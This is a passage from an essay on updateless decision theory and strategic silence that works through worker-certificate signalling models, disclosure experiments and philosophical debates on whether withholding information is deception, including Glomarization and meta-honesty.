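*Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) describes a single game without a predictor that seems to demand a similar sacrifice. A coin toss decides whether the sea will be stormy. An attacker learns the result, then attacks by land or by sea. The defender sees only where the attack comes from, and either fights or runs. The attacker's points, which the defender wants to keep as low as possible, are:

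| | Land, defender runs | Land, defender fights | Sea, defender runs | Sea, defender fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 9 | −11 | −1 | −31 |
| Calm | 9 | −11 | 9 | 19 |

If the attacker uses the sea only in calm weather, a defender who knows this will run from every sea attack and fight every land attack, so the attacker averages −1. If she also attacks by sea in a third of storms, she averages at least 2/3 whatever the defender does. The essay presents these storm attacks as doomed because, if the defender fights, she loses 20 points more than she would by land.

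But she makes no sacrifice against a defender who plays as well as she does. His best strategy is to fight every land attack and run from two thirds of sea attacks. A sea attack in a storm is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−31) = −11, the same as a land attack, so she could update on the storm and still be willing to attack by sea. She expects to lose the 20 points only if the defender always fights, and if she knew he would fight whatever her strategy, she should never attack by sea in a storm. For Player A, however, hiding a low card still costs 25 cents even when B correctly understands that she hides both cards.

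### An employer who knows only the population

Most employers see many applicants and learn roughly how often able people go without certificates. One worker's policy has almost no effect on that rate, but a large group of workers who together refuse to get certificates can change it.

Let u be the share of able workers who refuse, and suppose that the other able workers buy. For every 100 less able workers without certificates, there are 100u able ones. The wage for an uncertified worker is therefore

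(50 + 100u) / (1 + u) = 50 + 50u/(1 + u)

Workers who refuse to buy evidence get the silent wage whether or not they are able. Workers who buy it when able get 90 if they are able and the silent wage if they are not.

| Share of able workers who refuse | Silent wage, and a refuser's average | Average for those who buy if able |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50 | 70 |
| 20% | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 78.3 |
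| 67% | 70 | 80 |
| 80% | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Almost all | 75 | 82.5 |

If nobody refused, everyone would average 70. A group whose members all decide alike therefore gains by refusing only if it includes more than two thirds of the able workers. With 20% of them, its members average about 58, which is 12 less than if they had all bought certificates. At a price of f, the required share is (50 − f)/(50 + f), which is 35% at a price of 24 and 96% at a price of 1.

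In every row of the table, the buyers do better than the refusers. They receive the higher silent wage when they are less able, and they give up nothing when they are able. A lone refuser whose choice is linked to nobody else's therefore always loses, because her able self gives up between 15 and 40 and her less able self gets the same wage as before.

The reason other able workers are silent also matters. Some may have no access to the test, or may never have thought about it. These workers raise the silent wage whatever anyone else decides, so others gain less by refusing. If a quarter of able workers would go without certificates anyway, the silent wage is already 60, and someone who buys when able averages 75. If all the remaining able workers refused together, they would also get 75. If more than a quarter would go without certificates anyway, no group can gain by refusing at this price.

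An updateless worker facing such an employer must therefore estimate what share of able workers will decide as she does because they reason as she does. This excludes workers who don't buy evidence out of habit or lack of money, since they wouldn't buy it even if she did. Few workers have heard of updateless decision theory, and fewer would act on it, so a realistic estimate is probably far below two thirds.

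### Experiments on silence

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) ran the experiment closest to this model, reported in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*. They put people in groups of six and randomly gave them productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Each could pay to reveal her productivity and receive it as her wage. Those who stayed silent received the actual average productivity of their group's silent members. Nobody played the employer, so a silent worker could not gain from an employer's naivety.

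In theory, everyone except the least productive worker should reveal. Altogether 402 people took part, 264 of them in the four main versions of the game. Revealing cost either 100 or 28, and participants either chose without seeing what the others were doing or could watch the others' choices and change their own for five minutes. Among the five types who should reveal, the rates were:

| | Could not see others' choices | Could see others' choices |
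|---|---|---|
| Revealing costs 100 | 55% | about 67% |
| Revealing costs 28 | about 78% | 95% |

Benndorf and colleagues explain the low rates of revealing by limited foresight. When the cost is 100, the most productive worker does better by revealing even if nobody else does. The second has to foresee that the first will reveal, the third has to foresee what the second will do, and so on. Much of the silence in this game seems to come from people who did not follow this reasoning to the end, rather than from people who did and declined on principle. An observer therefore has little reason to assume that a silent person is declining on principle.

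One worker's refusal to reveal can keep the others silent if they can see it and revealing costs enough. If everyone in a group stays silent, each gets 483. If five reveal at a cost of 100, the average income is only about 400. The most productive worker gets 507 by revealing, so she would give up 24 to keep everyone silent. If the others saw her stay silent, they would have no reason to reveal, since the second worker would get 482 by revealing and 483 by staying silent. At a cost of 28, the most productive worker would have to give up 96, and the second and third workers would still gain by revealing.

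One person can thus hold a small pool together if revealing is expensive and the others are watching. But this helps the other members of her group. To benefit herself when she draws a lower productivity, she needs whoever draws 607 to stay silent too. An updateless participant would therefore have to follow a consistent policy and also believe that the others reason as she does.

The observers in Jin and colleagues' game were human receivers, whose anonymous partners changed from round to round, so they could learn how senders in general behaved but not what any one sender's policy was. When senders had a 1, the lowest number, they reported it only 11% of the time. In further sessions, where 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, the numbers that senders withheld averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average. The researchers estimated that most receivers either understood almost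 fully that senders withhold bad numbers or hardly took it into account.

A sender who always stayed silent would have done badly in the main game, where receivers without feedback guessed a little over 2.2 on average when no number was reported. If receivers believe the numbers they are shown, a sender who reports every 3, 4 and 5 and hides the rest gets an average guess of about 3.3. Even if receivers knew that a sender never reported anything, their best guess would be 3. Selective reporting therefore beats a policy of refusal that everyone understands when enough observers are lenient about silence.

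The wording of a refusal can matter as much as the refusal itself. In the first of six experiments on doctors' online profiles in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read asked 493 people to estimate a missing patient rating on a scale from 0 to 100. They guessed 77.0 on average if the researchers had removed the rating at random, 75.9 if the doctor "did not provide" it, and 70.4 if the doctor "refused to provide" it. The first two averages did not differ significantly, so people treated a rating the doctor "did not provide" much as they treated one removed at random.

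The second experiment, with 1,104 people, measured how good a trustworthiness rating had to be before a doctor would gain by showing it. Ratings ran from 51 to 99.

| How the profile treated the rating | Rating at which showing it starts to pay |
|---|---|
| No mention of it | 86.6 |
| A labelled blank space | 83.4 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77.0 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64.3 |

Even in the last case, patients were more willing to choose the doctor than one who disclosed a rating of 52. In the third experiment, the researchers asked 709 people why a rating might be missing. Most thought the doctor had withheld it deliberately, but only one inferred that it was probably the worst possible rating. People became as sceptical as the theory predicts only in the fourth experiment, where 117 students compared four profiles side by side. A doctor who had "declined to disclose" poor information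 did about as well as one who disclosed it, whereas a doctor with a blank space did considerably better.

Anyone who wants credit for a policy of refusing has to make the policy known, but these results suggest that drawing attention to a refusal makes people think worse of her. Patients in these experiments learned only that the doctor had refused. They did not learn that the doctor would also have withheld an excellent rating, which is what an updateless refuser would want them to believe. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would give such a policy credit if they knew about it.

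The last two experiments give patients little reason to assume such a policy. Of 310 people who played doctors, 28% disclosed a trustworthiness rating of 50, 54% a rating of 70, and 88% a rating of 80. Only 9% of their explanations showed any awareness that patients might respond to a missing rating. Among 56 physicians and other health professionals, 15% disclosed the low rating and 80% the high one. Someone who knows only these figures should take a missing rating as bad news, however principled the doctor is.

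### Staying silent for one's own benefit

An observer might also credit a silent person with more ability than someone who shows a certificate. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998), in *Too Cool for School?*, call this countersignalling. The most able people stay silent to distinguish themselves from average people, and rely on other information to show that they are not the least able.

In their example, low, medium and high types are equally common and worth 100, 600 and 900 to an employer. In an interview, each may mention having had good grades at school. Medium and high types can do so for free, while a low type would have to lie, at an expected cost of 600. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises high types, never praises low types, and praises medium types half the time. Suppose the employer expects only medium types to mention their grades. The incomes are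 then:

| Type | Mentions grades | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 900 |
| Medium | 600 | 1/2 × 900 + 1/2 × 100 = 500 |
| Low | 600 − 600 = 0 | 100 |

Each type does best by acting as the employer expects. The high type gains 300 by saying nothing because she knows the boss will praise her, but silence is too risky for a medium type.

Feltovich and colleagues tested a similar game in eight sessions of 16 people each, most of them undergraduates. High types received a small bonus for choosing a good grade, so they had to give up the bonus to countersignal. In half of the sessions, a separate test gave employers useful information, because high types always passed it and low types always failed. In the first three rounds, high types chose the good grade 98% of the time in both kinds of session. By rounds 10 to 12, they still chose it 95% of the time where the test was uninformative,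 but only 56% where it was informative. The theory predicts that the 56% should fall to zero, and the difference between high and medium types in these sessions was at best marginally significant. People can evidently learn to countersignal, but slowly and incompletely.

An able worker with excellent references might therefore decline a certificate solely because she expects to earn more by doing so, whereas an updateless refuser accepts lower pay. An employer may be unable to tell the two apart, or to tell either from a worker who has nothing to show. If he often meets countersignallers with good references, he may pay more to a worker who has similar references and shows no certificate, but this does not help a less able worker whose references are poor.

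Silence can also last because no type gains by revealing itself, as in the example of the buyer who values a monopolist's product at 80 or 50. If no buyer proves her value, the monopolist charges everyone 50.

But this depends on what the seller expects. If he believes that buyers with the lower value always prove it, he charges silent buyers 80. A buyer who values the product at 50 then gains nothing whether she proves her value or stays silent, so she may as well prove it, and the seller's expectation is correct. The buyer's average gain is 15 if sellers expect everyone to stay silent, and 0 if they expect buyers with the lower value to prove it.

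Ali and colleagues, in *From Design to Disclosure*, show how wide the range of such outcomes is. They require that no type gains by revealing everything. They also assume that the receiver can respond to any statement as if the sender were some "worst-case type", and that no sender who could truthfully make the statement would prefer this response to revealing everything. With a further continuity condition, any pair of average payoffs that the two sides could reach if the sender committed in advance can also be reached, at least approximately, in an equilibrium without commitment. Some of these equilibria leave the sender worse off than if disclosure were impossible.

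A buyer who updates loses nothing by following the equilibrium with full silence, so the seller only has to know what buyers generally do. An able worker, by contrast, gains by proving her ability whenever the certificate costs less than 25. General knowledge of how workers behave therefore cannot sustain pooling unless many of them are willing to give up that gain.

### Revealing evidence on conditions

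Refusing all evidence prevents useful responses as well as harmful ones. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study agents who can make disclosure depend on what the other party has committed to do.

In one example, two countries dispute a territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks this unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country would attack if it knew the weak point. It would not attack a site at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong country therefore refuses inspection and goes to war, although both sides could do better by dividing the territory peacefully.

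With a conditional commitment, the second country admits the inspectors only if the first has committed to divide fairly and not attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome in which each type of each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. If a player offers a different commitment, the others withhold their information and punish that player. The players choose their commitments after learning their own types, so none has to give weight to a type it could have had but doesn't.

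These commitments work only if each side can check what the other has bound itself to do. One way is to have computer programs act for the players and read each other's source code. Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this work to private information and also give a version for players whose programs are not exact copies.

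The same idea could apply to the certificate if the employer had a use for it besides setting wages, such as assigning people to more suitable jobs. An able worker could adopt a policy of showing her certificate only if he had committed to use it for that purpose, keep it confidential, and go on paying certified and uncertified workers alike. Her less able self would keep the pooled wage, and the employer would still learn who is able. But if the employer and the worker can check each other's commitments this well, he could probably also verify a policy of refusing everything, so she should compare the two policies before choosing to refuse everything.

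## Whether refusing is a form of deception

An able worker who declines a certificate for the sake of her less able counterfactual self keeps an employer from learning something he wants to know. Someone could accept every step of the argument for refusing and still object that the policy is dishonest.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person that she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A worker who shows no certificate and says nothing about it makes no statement, so she does not lie. The exception is silence that people have agreed to treat as a statement. In a 1987 California case, a court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for not raising his hand in response to questions, which amounted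 to answering no. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, likewise allows that silence may be a lie where others can construe it as a communication. If a form told applicants to leave a box blank unless they had failed the test, an applicant who had failed would lie by leaving it blank.

People can also mislead by telling the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, that week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. An applicant would mislead an employer in the same way if she explained her missing certificate by saying that the test centre is two hours away, when that was not her reason.

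On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause him to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this by staying silent. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is also deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought it was, and called it "negative deception." On their view, a man deceives his wife if he hides part of a newspaper so that she won't read about a distant earthquake. Critics reply that being ignorant is different from being mistaken, as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Joseph Ellin took a position in between. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes him as saying that deliberately withholding information is deception where it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

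In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon calls a speaker reticent when she leaves out something she thinks irrelevant to the exchange, such as her salary when chatting to a stranger on a plane. If she thinks what she leaves out is relevant, she is keeping a secret. A worker who says nothing about her ability to an employer keeps a secret by this definition, since her ability is plainly relevant to the employer. Mahon does not count secrets as deception, but he argues that keeping one needs a moral justification, though a weaker one than lying needs.

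### The argument that refusing deceives

The jurist Richard Posner made a forceful case against this kind of secrecy. Posner, in *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, compares people who conceal facts about themselves with sellers who describe their goods falsely or incompletely, since people "sell" themselves too. One of his examples is a worker who hides a serious health problem from an employer. In a later passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, he calls concealment for the sake of better terms "a species of fraud." Posner was not discussing updateless agents, but his view suggests an argument against them:

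1. A policy of refusing the certificate aims to keep the employer from learning the truth.
2. If the worker is less able, she profits from his ignorance.
3. Profiting from ignorance that one has arranged is deceiving.
4. So the policy is deceptive.

Not every agent who refuses to buy evidence does so to keep others ignorant. Take the worker who is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50, and who would have to pay 10 for a certificate. Suppose a former boss will tell every employer, for free, whether she is able. If she never buys a certificate, she gets 100 when able and 50 when less able. This averages 75, the same as she would get if employers learned nothing. By her prior, she doesn't care whether they find out, and she refuses only to save the price of the certificate. In the card game, however, the whole point of the policy is secrecy, because player A loses twice as much on average if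 B works out her card. A risk-averse worker also refuses partly for secrecy.

The less able worker does profit from the employer's ignorance, since he pays her 75 instead of 50. The same policy costs the able worker 25 in wages, so an employer who hires many refusers breaks even. An employer who hires only one refuser and finds that she is less able has still lost 25, and the 25 he would have saved if she had been able does not make up for it. But he knew the odds when he hired her, and the wage was fair given those odds.

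The step from profiting to deceiving is the weakest in the argument. Posner defends the shrewd bargainer, who profits by not telling the other side what he thinks the goods are worth. It is also hard to find a worker who both arranges the employer's ignorance and profits from it. A less able worker cannot get a certificate, so she behaves the same way whether or not she would have bought one if able. The able worker does withhold evidence, but she ends up 15 poorer for it.

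An objector can answer that the same agent follows the policy in both cases and is responsible for all of it. A defender of refusing cannot easily reject this, because her own argument depends on treating the two cases as parts of a single choice. She does better to question whether leaving someone ignorant is deception, which depends on how deception is defined.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, offers one designed for strategic situations. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it, and whether it does damage depends on its consequences. In the version of *Lying and deception in games* that the Journal of Political Economy published, a deceptive message leaves the receiver with beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have done. Suppose that the employer knows the worker's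 policy of refusing, and so gives a probability of 1/2 that she is able. The definitions then give different verdicts:

| What counts as deceiving | An able worker who declines | A less able worker who stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a false belief | No | No |
| Causing a false belief, or intentionally leaving someone ignorant | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving beliefs farther from the truth than another message would | Yes | Only if she could credibly admit that she is less able |

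The able worker is the clearest deceiver by Sobel's test, because she could have raised the employer's probability that she is able from 1/2 to 1. Instead, she has led him to underestimate her, and he pays 75 for someone worth 100. Sobel's distinction between deception and damage is useful here because this deception does the employer no harm.

If deception includes leaving someone ignorant, the argument's third premise is close to true by definition. But then secret ballots and anonymous peer review also involve deception, and few people think them wrong, so an objector who uses the word this broadly needs another reason to condemn the policy. One reason, which Mahon says Fallis has given elsewhere, is that leaving someone ignorant manipulates his beliefs, and through them his behaviour, just as deceiving him does. This is a serious point against player A, who wants B to name a lower probability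 for a high card than B would if he knew the card. It is less persuasive against the worker, who expects the same average wage whatever the employer believes.

### An employer who knows the policy

An employer who knows the worker's policy believes nothing false about her. She has not lied to him, and he assigns a probability of 1/2 to something that is true half the time. He would know more if she bought certificates when she could, but he knows no less than he did before she applied.

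Krauss (2019), in *Three Essays on Applied Epistemology*, treats epistemic damage, the harm a person suffers by being misled, as an increase in the inaccuracy of that person's probabilities. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. An employer who starts with a probability of 1/2 that the worker is able has an inaccuracy of 1/4 whether she is able or not. Her refusal leaves it at 1/4, so she has done him no epistemic damage compared with where he began. If the baseline is instead what he would have known had she followed the usual practice of buying the certificate when able, the damage is the full 1/4. The reply therefore assumes that he was not entitled to the certificate.

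A critic may also think the reply excuses too much, since people can get used to lies as well. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* imagines a predator that copies the flashes its prey uses as a mating signal. Once the prey has adapted, it treats a flash as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, so the signal no longer shifts its expectations in the wrong direction. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that the signal is then no longer deceptive, although they acknowledge that it seems deceptive. If they are right, a company whose executives lie constantly could defend itself by pointing out that everybody knows they lie.

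The refusing worker, like the executives, can say in her defence that her audience has allowed for what she does. Unlike them, she can also say that she has asserted nothing false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that agents in economic models in the tradition of Grossman and Milgrom also assert nothing false, because they can withhold information but not lie.

The essay *Meta-Honesty* cites seven experiments, with 3,883 participants in all, on lies and omissions meant to help the other person. Those communicating often thought it more ethical to omit information than to tell such a lie, while the people they were communicating with often thought the lie was more ethical. An employer may therefore find an applicant's silence less honourable than she does.

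### Refusing to confirm or deny

People who want to keep secrets without lying sometimes use a policy called Glomarization, named after a ship the CIA wanted to keep secret. Someone who Glomarizes refuses to confirm or deny anything she would want to conceal if it were true, whether or not it is true. The *Glomarization FAQ* (2023) explains why she must refuse in both cases. Suppose the police ask a man whether he has killed someone, robbed a bank, sold drugs or urinated in public, and he has done only the last. If he truthfully denies the first three and declines to answer the last, the police know what he did.

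In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky explicitly describes the policy in terms of counterfactual selves. Suppose he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from the authorities. If a friend asks what he was doing, he can safely say "I can't confirm or deny" only if he would have said the same after a night at home. The self who stayed home must therefore give an awkward answer to protect the self who hid the fugitive, just as an able worker declines the certificate to protect a less able one.

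The FAQ also mentions its author cooperating with hypothetical versions of himself, but says that his case doesn't depend on this. He expects that someday someone will ask him a question he doesn't want to answer honestly, and that is reason enough to refuse consistently. A follower of CDT could accept this argument, but it doesn't help the job applicant, because her ability will probably be the same next year.

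Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can Glomarize consistently. Even after an ordinary evening at home, he would have to refuse to say what he had been doing, because some counterfactual self was hiding a fugitive. There are so many such selves that he could never answer a question about his life. The policy would also fail in practice, because officers at his door would not know about his past refusals and would take this one as a confession. He thinks the policy works for narrower questions, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or whether he wrote an anonymous story.

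One answer to this is to refuse selectively. The FAQ recommends comparing the harm of a truthful answer in the bad case with its benefit in the good case, weighting each by its probability. A suspect should refuse to answer the police. But someone who has won a $1,000,000 lottery that is closed to Canadians should say where she lives, even if she would mildly prefer to keep her address private. An updateless agent makes the same comparison between a loss to one of its possible selves and a gain to another.

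The FAQ also suggests refusing at random. If its author robbed a bank on 1% of days, he could refuse to answer on 2% of days, or on 10% to be safer. The FAQ doesn't say how much secrecy this would buy. If he refuses on every day he robs a bank and on enough other days to reach the chosen rate, then the probability that he robbed a bank on a day when he refuses is:

| Share of days on which he refuses | Probability of a robbery, given a refusal |
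|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Refusing on 2% of days keeps the police from being sure, but they would still take a 50% probability very seriously. Partial refusal works similarly for the worker. If she declines the certificate half the time when able, and employers know this, she averages 72.5, halfway between the 70 she gets by always buying it when able and the 75 from never buying it.

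Another proposal, in *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, is to attach "or I don't want to tell you" to every answer about one's life. The speaker can then share harmless facts without saying anything false. Commenters pointed out the social drawbacks of talking like this, and one said they would value a friendship less if it had such a convention. Another noted that people who have things to hide are more likely to adopt such a policy. *Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* concludes that people can have only two of the three things in its title. Anyone who wants normal conversations has to accept imperfect Glomarizing and therefore give up some honesty or some privacy. One commenter replied that being mostly honest and mostly consistent is probably enough to protect most of one's privacy.

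Consistency is much easier for the job applicant, because she has to refuse only one document and any questions that would reveal the same fact. She can still be tempted to make an exception. In a 2024 addendum to the FAQ, its author admits to having sometimes told the truth in the heat of the moment. An able worker who declines the test but hints that she would have passed reveals most of what she was supposed to withhold.

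She can, however, talk openly about her policy. Yudkowsky proposes a rule he calls meta-honesty, which is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to be absolutely honest about the circumstances in which one would lie. The people who ask about those circumstances should avoid probing for the secret itself. If an employer asks the worker whether she would have shown a certificate if she could, a true refuser can answer "no" without revealing whether she is able. A less able worker who would have bought one would have to answer "yes" to be honest, which would reveal that she couldn't.

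This less able worker has a motive to claim that she would have refused anyway, which would be a lie by the traditional definition. The claim raises her wage from 50 to 75 if the employer believes her, and she gives up nothing by making it. A policy of refusing does not require any lies, but it lets other people profit by lying, so employers who understand this will not take an applicant's word for her policy.

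Yudkowsky once called his rule a "Bayesian" code of honesty, because a listener who fully understood it would never update in the wrong direction on anything he said. He concedes that a lie told under the rule is "still deception," because a listener who has heard the rule explained won't have every exception in mind. He therefore asks whether he could defend the lie to someone who had never heard of meta-honesty. A refusing worker can ask whether she could defend her silence to an employer who had never heard of her policy, and most employers won't have.

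### When the employer does not know the policy

An employer who has never thought about missing certificates may pay every silent worker 75. One might expect a refusing worker to take advantage of him, but it is the ordinary worker, who buys a certificate when able, who does so:

| | A worker who always refuses | A worker who buys if able |
|---|---|---|
| Employer pays silent workers 75 | Pays 75 on average for work worth 75 | Pays 87.5 on average for work worth 75 |
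| Employer pays silent workers 50 | Pays 50 on average for work worth 75 | Pays 75 on average for work worth 75 |

The employer who draws no inference from silence is right about the refuser, whose silence carries no information, but wrong about the ordinary worker, who is silent only when she is less able. Many observers in the disclosure experiments made a similar mistake. An employer who pays silent workers 50 is mistaken about the refuser, but the mistake is in his favour.

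The employer's ignorance of a refuser's policy therefore does not by itself make her silence deceptive. Her silence becomes deceptive if she encourages a false explanation for it, for example by letting him think that nobody told her about the test. He would then have a false belief that she intended him to have, even if the wage he paid was fair.

### Showing only good results

A worker who doesn't know her own ability might take a perfect test in private, at a cost of 10, and show the result only if she passes. If the employer assumes that workers who show no result have never taken the test, he pays her 100 if she passes and 75 if she doesn't. She averages 87.5 − 10 = 77.5, compared with 75 if she never takes the test. The extra 2.5 depends on the employer's mistake. If he knew what she was doing, he would pay her 50 when she showed no result, and she would average only 65.

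When a worker secretly takes the test, fails and says nothing, the employer falsely believes that she has never taken it and thinks too well of her. If she intends this, she deceives him even by the narrow definition. An updateless theory doesn't prevent this. If she cares only about her income and the employer is this naive, testing in secret is the best policy as judged by her prior. Choosing by policy can lead an agent to refuse evidence that would favour her, but it doesn't make her honest unless she also cares about honesty or about the people she deals with.

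She can also mislead with a true result. Suppose that able workers pass a less reliable test 80% of the time and less able workers pass it 40% of the time. One pass in a single attempt raises the employer's probability that she is able from 1/2 to 2/3, and her wage to about 83. If workers can take the test up to three times and show only their first pass, an able worker has a 99.2% chance of getting a pass to show, and a less able worker has a 78.4% chance. An employer who knew about the extra attempts would raise his probability only to about 0.56 and pay about 78. Her certificate is genuine, but he overpays because he thinks she took the test only once.

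*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses how to listen to a clever arguer, who reports only the facts that favour one conclusion. In the comments, Yudkowsky explains that the probability the listener assigns to that conclusion should rise with each new point, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener has learned that there are no more points. Similarly, if a candidate could have taken a test many times but shows an employer only one pass, the employer should wonder why she has shown only one.

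### A duty to disclose

Silence can also be deceptive when the observer has a right to the information. Mahon quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who holds that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Suppose a hospital requires its surgeons to report any unusual rate of complications. Patients will take a surgeon's silence to mean that her rate is normal, and if it isn't, her silence gives them a false belief.

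"Expectation" can mean a prediction or an entitlement. Where able workers usually buy certificates, an employer predicts that an able applicant will show him one. If that prediction created a duty, an able worker who didn't buy a certificate would wrong him by letting him pay her too little. So it makes more sense to read Carson as talking about what people are entitled to expect, and an employer is not entitled to a certificate just because other applicants bring one.

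An agent cannot escape a real duty by saying she would have kept silent whatever the facts were. If the surgeon openly refuses to report, her patients may not form a false belief, but she has still broken the rule. When she reasons from the prior, she weighs gains and losses among her own possible selves, and none of them can release her from what she owes to someone else.

A duty to disclose what one knows doesn't require one to find out more. Posner argues that forcing people to share information they have paid to acquire gives them less reason to acquire it. He thinks a house owner should probably have to disclose hidden defects, since she learns of them at little or no cost by living there. If the law made workers disclose every test result, the worker who doesn't know her ability would average 65 if she took the private test and 75 if she didn't, so she would not take it. The duty would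 end her selective reporting, but the employer would learn nothing more about her.

### When the employer could use the information

In the basic example, a certificate changes what workers are paid but not how much they produce. Often, though, an employer can increase production by knowing which workers are able. Suppose that an able worker produces 140 in a special job where a less able worker produces nothing. The employer still pays a certified worker 100 and keeps the remaining 40. He won't put an untested worker in the special job, since she would produce 70 there on average, compared with 75 in an ordinary job.

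| | She buys if able | She never buys | Change from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's average income after the fee | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Employer's average profit | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 90 | 75 | −15 |

An updateless worker who cares only about her own income still refuses, though this costs the employer four times what it saves her. She does not deceive him by the narrow definition, because he knows her policy and knows that half of the workers he puts in ordinary jobs would have been better placed elsewhere. His complaint is that she has withheld something valuable, and it is equally strong whether or not that counts as deception.

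Posner thinks the law should not protect a secret that would reduce society's total output by misleading others. In the basic example, refusing raises the total because nobody pays for the certificate. In this example it lowers the total by 15, so much of his economic case against secrecy applies even though the employer is not misled. Mahon's objection to keeping secrets also applies here. He argues that the secret-keeper treats the other person as less deserving of information than herself, since she would want to be told if their positions were reversed. A worker who imagined herself as the employer would have nothing to complain about in the basic example, because he breaks even either way, but in this example she would lose 20.

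The conflict depends on how the employer and the worker divide the surplus. If wages rose to match output, an able worker would get 140 − 10 = 130 by buying the certificate. A policy of buying when able would then average 90, compared with 75 for refusing, so she would prefer to buy. Any share above a quarter of the surplus would be enough, because a quarter covers the price of the certificate. An employer could therefore end the conflict by offering 12 to any applicant who gets certified. She would average 76, and he would still make 14. A worker who cared about the employer's losses more than a quarter as much as her own gains would buy the certificate without the offer.

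### Deceiving oneself

A person who arranges to hear only good news about herself both chooses the policy and observes its results. If she hears nothing, she knows what policy led to the silence, as long as she remembers it. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this knowledge makes it impossible to bias an inquiry intentionally while aware of doing so.

He calls an inquiry biased if a person expects it, on average, to increase the support her evidence gives to some claim. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that her colleagues like her, and she asks a friend who knows the answer to tell her if they do and to say nothing if they don't. Her probability goes to 1 if he speaks and should go to 0 if he is silent. Her expected probability is still 0.6, so she has gained nothing by asking him to spare her feelings.

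Subtler methods face the same problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such a reader already expects a one-sided case. Like a juror who has heard only the prosecution, she should become more confident only if the case is stronger than she expected, and less confident if it is weaker. If she ignores how the books were selected, she may well end up with the belief she wanted, but only by reasoning badly. Salow also sets aside methods that depend on forgetting, such as asking a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular and then forgetting that you asked.

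Some theories of evidence seem to allow an exception. On these theories, a person who sees a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that it is red. If she sees a white wall under a red lamp and can't tell the difference, she doesn't get that evidence. In Salow's example, she asks a friend to paint a white wall red if she is popular and to shine a red light on it if she isn't. If she is popular, looking at the wall would prove it and raise her probability that she is popular from 0.6 to 1. If she isn't, she would learn nothing and stay at 0.6. On average, her probability would rise to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that people must always be able to tell from their evidence what evidence they have.

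Das draws a different conclusion in *The Value of Biased Information*, arguing that rationally biased inquiries are possible if evidence can include facts about the external world and rational people update by conditionalising. In his main example, a woman is about to look at and smell a wall that she thinks is 99% likely to be both red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. Her probability that the wall is both red and made of sandalwood rises in all three cases. It rises to 1 if the wall is what it seems, and to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, if one of her senses has misled her, because the other still rules out one of the two alternatives.

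Das shows that she may then have reason to refuse free evidence. Suppose she must choose between a certain payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood. By her prior, the bet is worth 0.99, so she prefers the certain payment. If she examined the wall, she would prefer the bet whatever she found. By her prior, switching to the bet would mean an expected loss of 0.0025, so she should choose before she enters the room.

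Her probabilities move in a predictable direction, as they did in the handkerchief example, where conditioning on which answer the owner gave solved the problem. Salow's principle would solve this problem similarly, since she would always know what evidence she had. An updateless agent does not need to settle that dispute before she looks at the wall. She can adopt a policy of taking the certain payment whatever she sees and smells, which is worth 0.9925 by her prior whether or not she looks. But once she has looked, she will have to turn down a bet that she then thinks is better.

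## Whether the reasoning is coherent

An able worker who declines an affordable certificate knows that she is able and that declining makes her poorer. A critic can say that she is making a mistake, even if she deceives nobody. Suppose again that a worker is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50 to an employer, that a certificate of ability costs 10, and that the employer works out the worker's own policy. If her policy is to refuse the certificate, she earns 15 less if she is able and 25 more if she is less able.

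### A cost for a self who does not exist

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett develops a causal theory whose followers choose policies and therefore pay in counterfactual mugging. Barnett considers the objection that only the actual world matters and still accepts paying, but admits to "no compelling argument" for it in that case. The argument comes instead from Parfit's hitchhiker, where an agent who sets aside what she has learned can give reliable assurances. But the hitchhiker pays a driver who has already saved her life, while the able worker has received nothing for her sacrifice.

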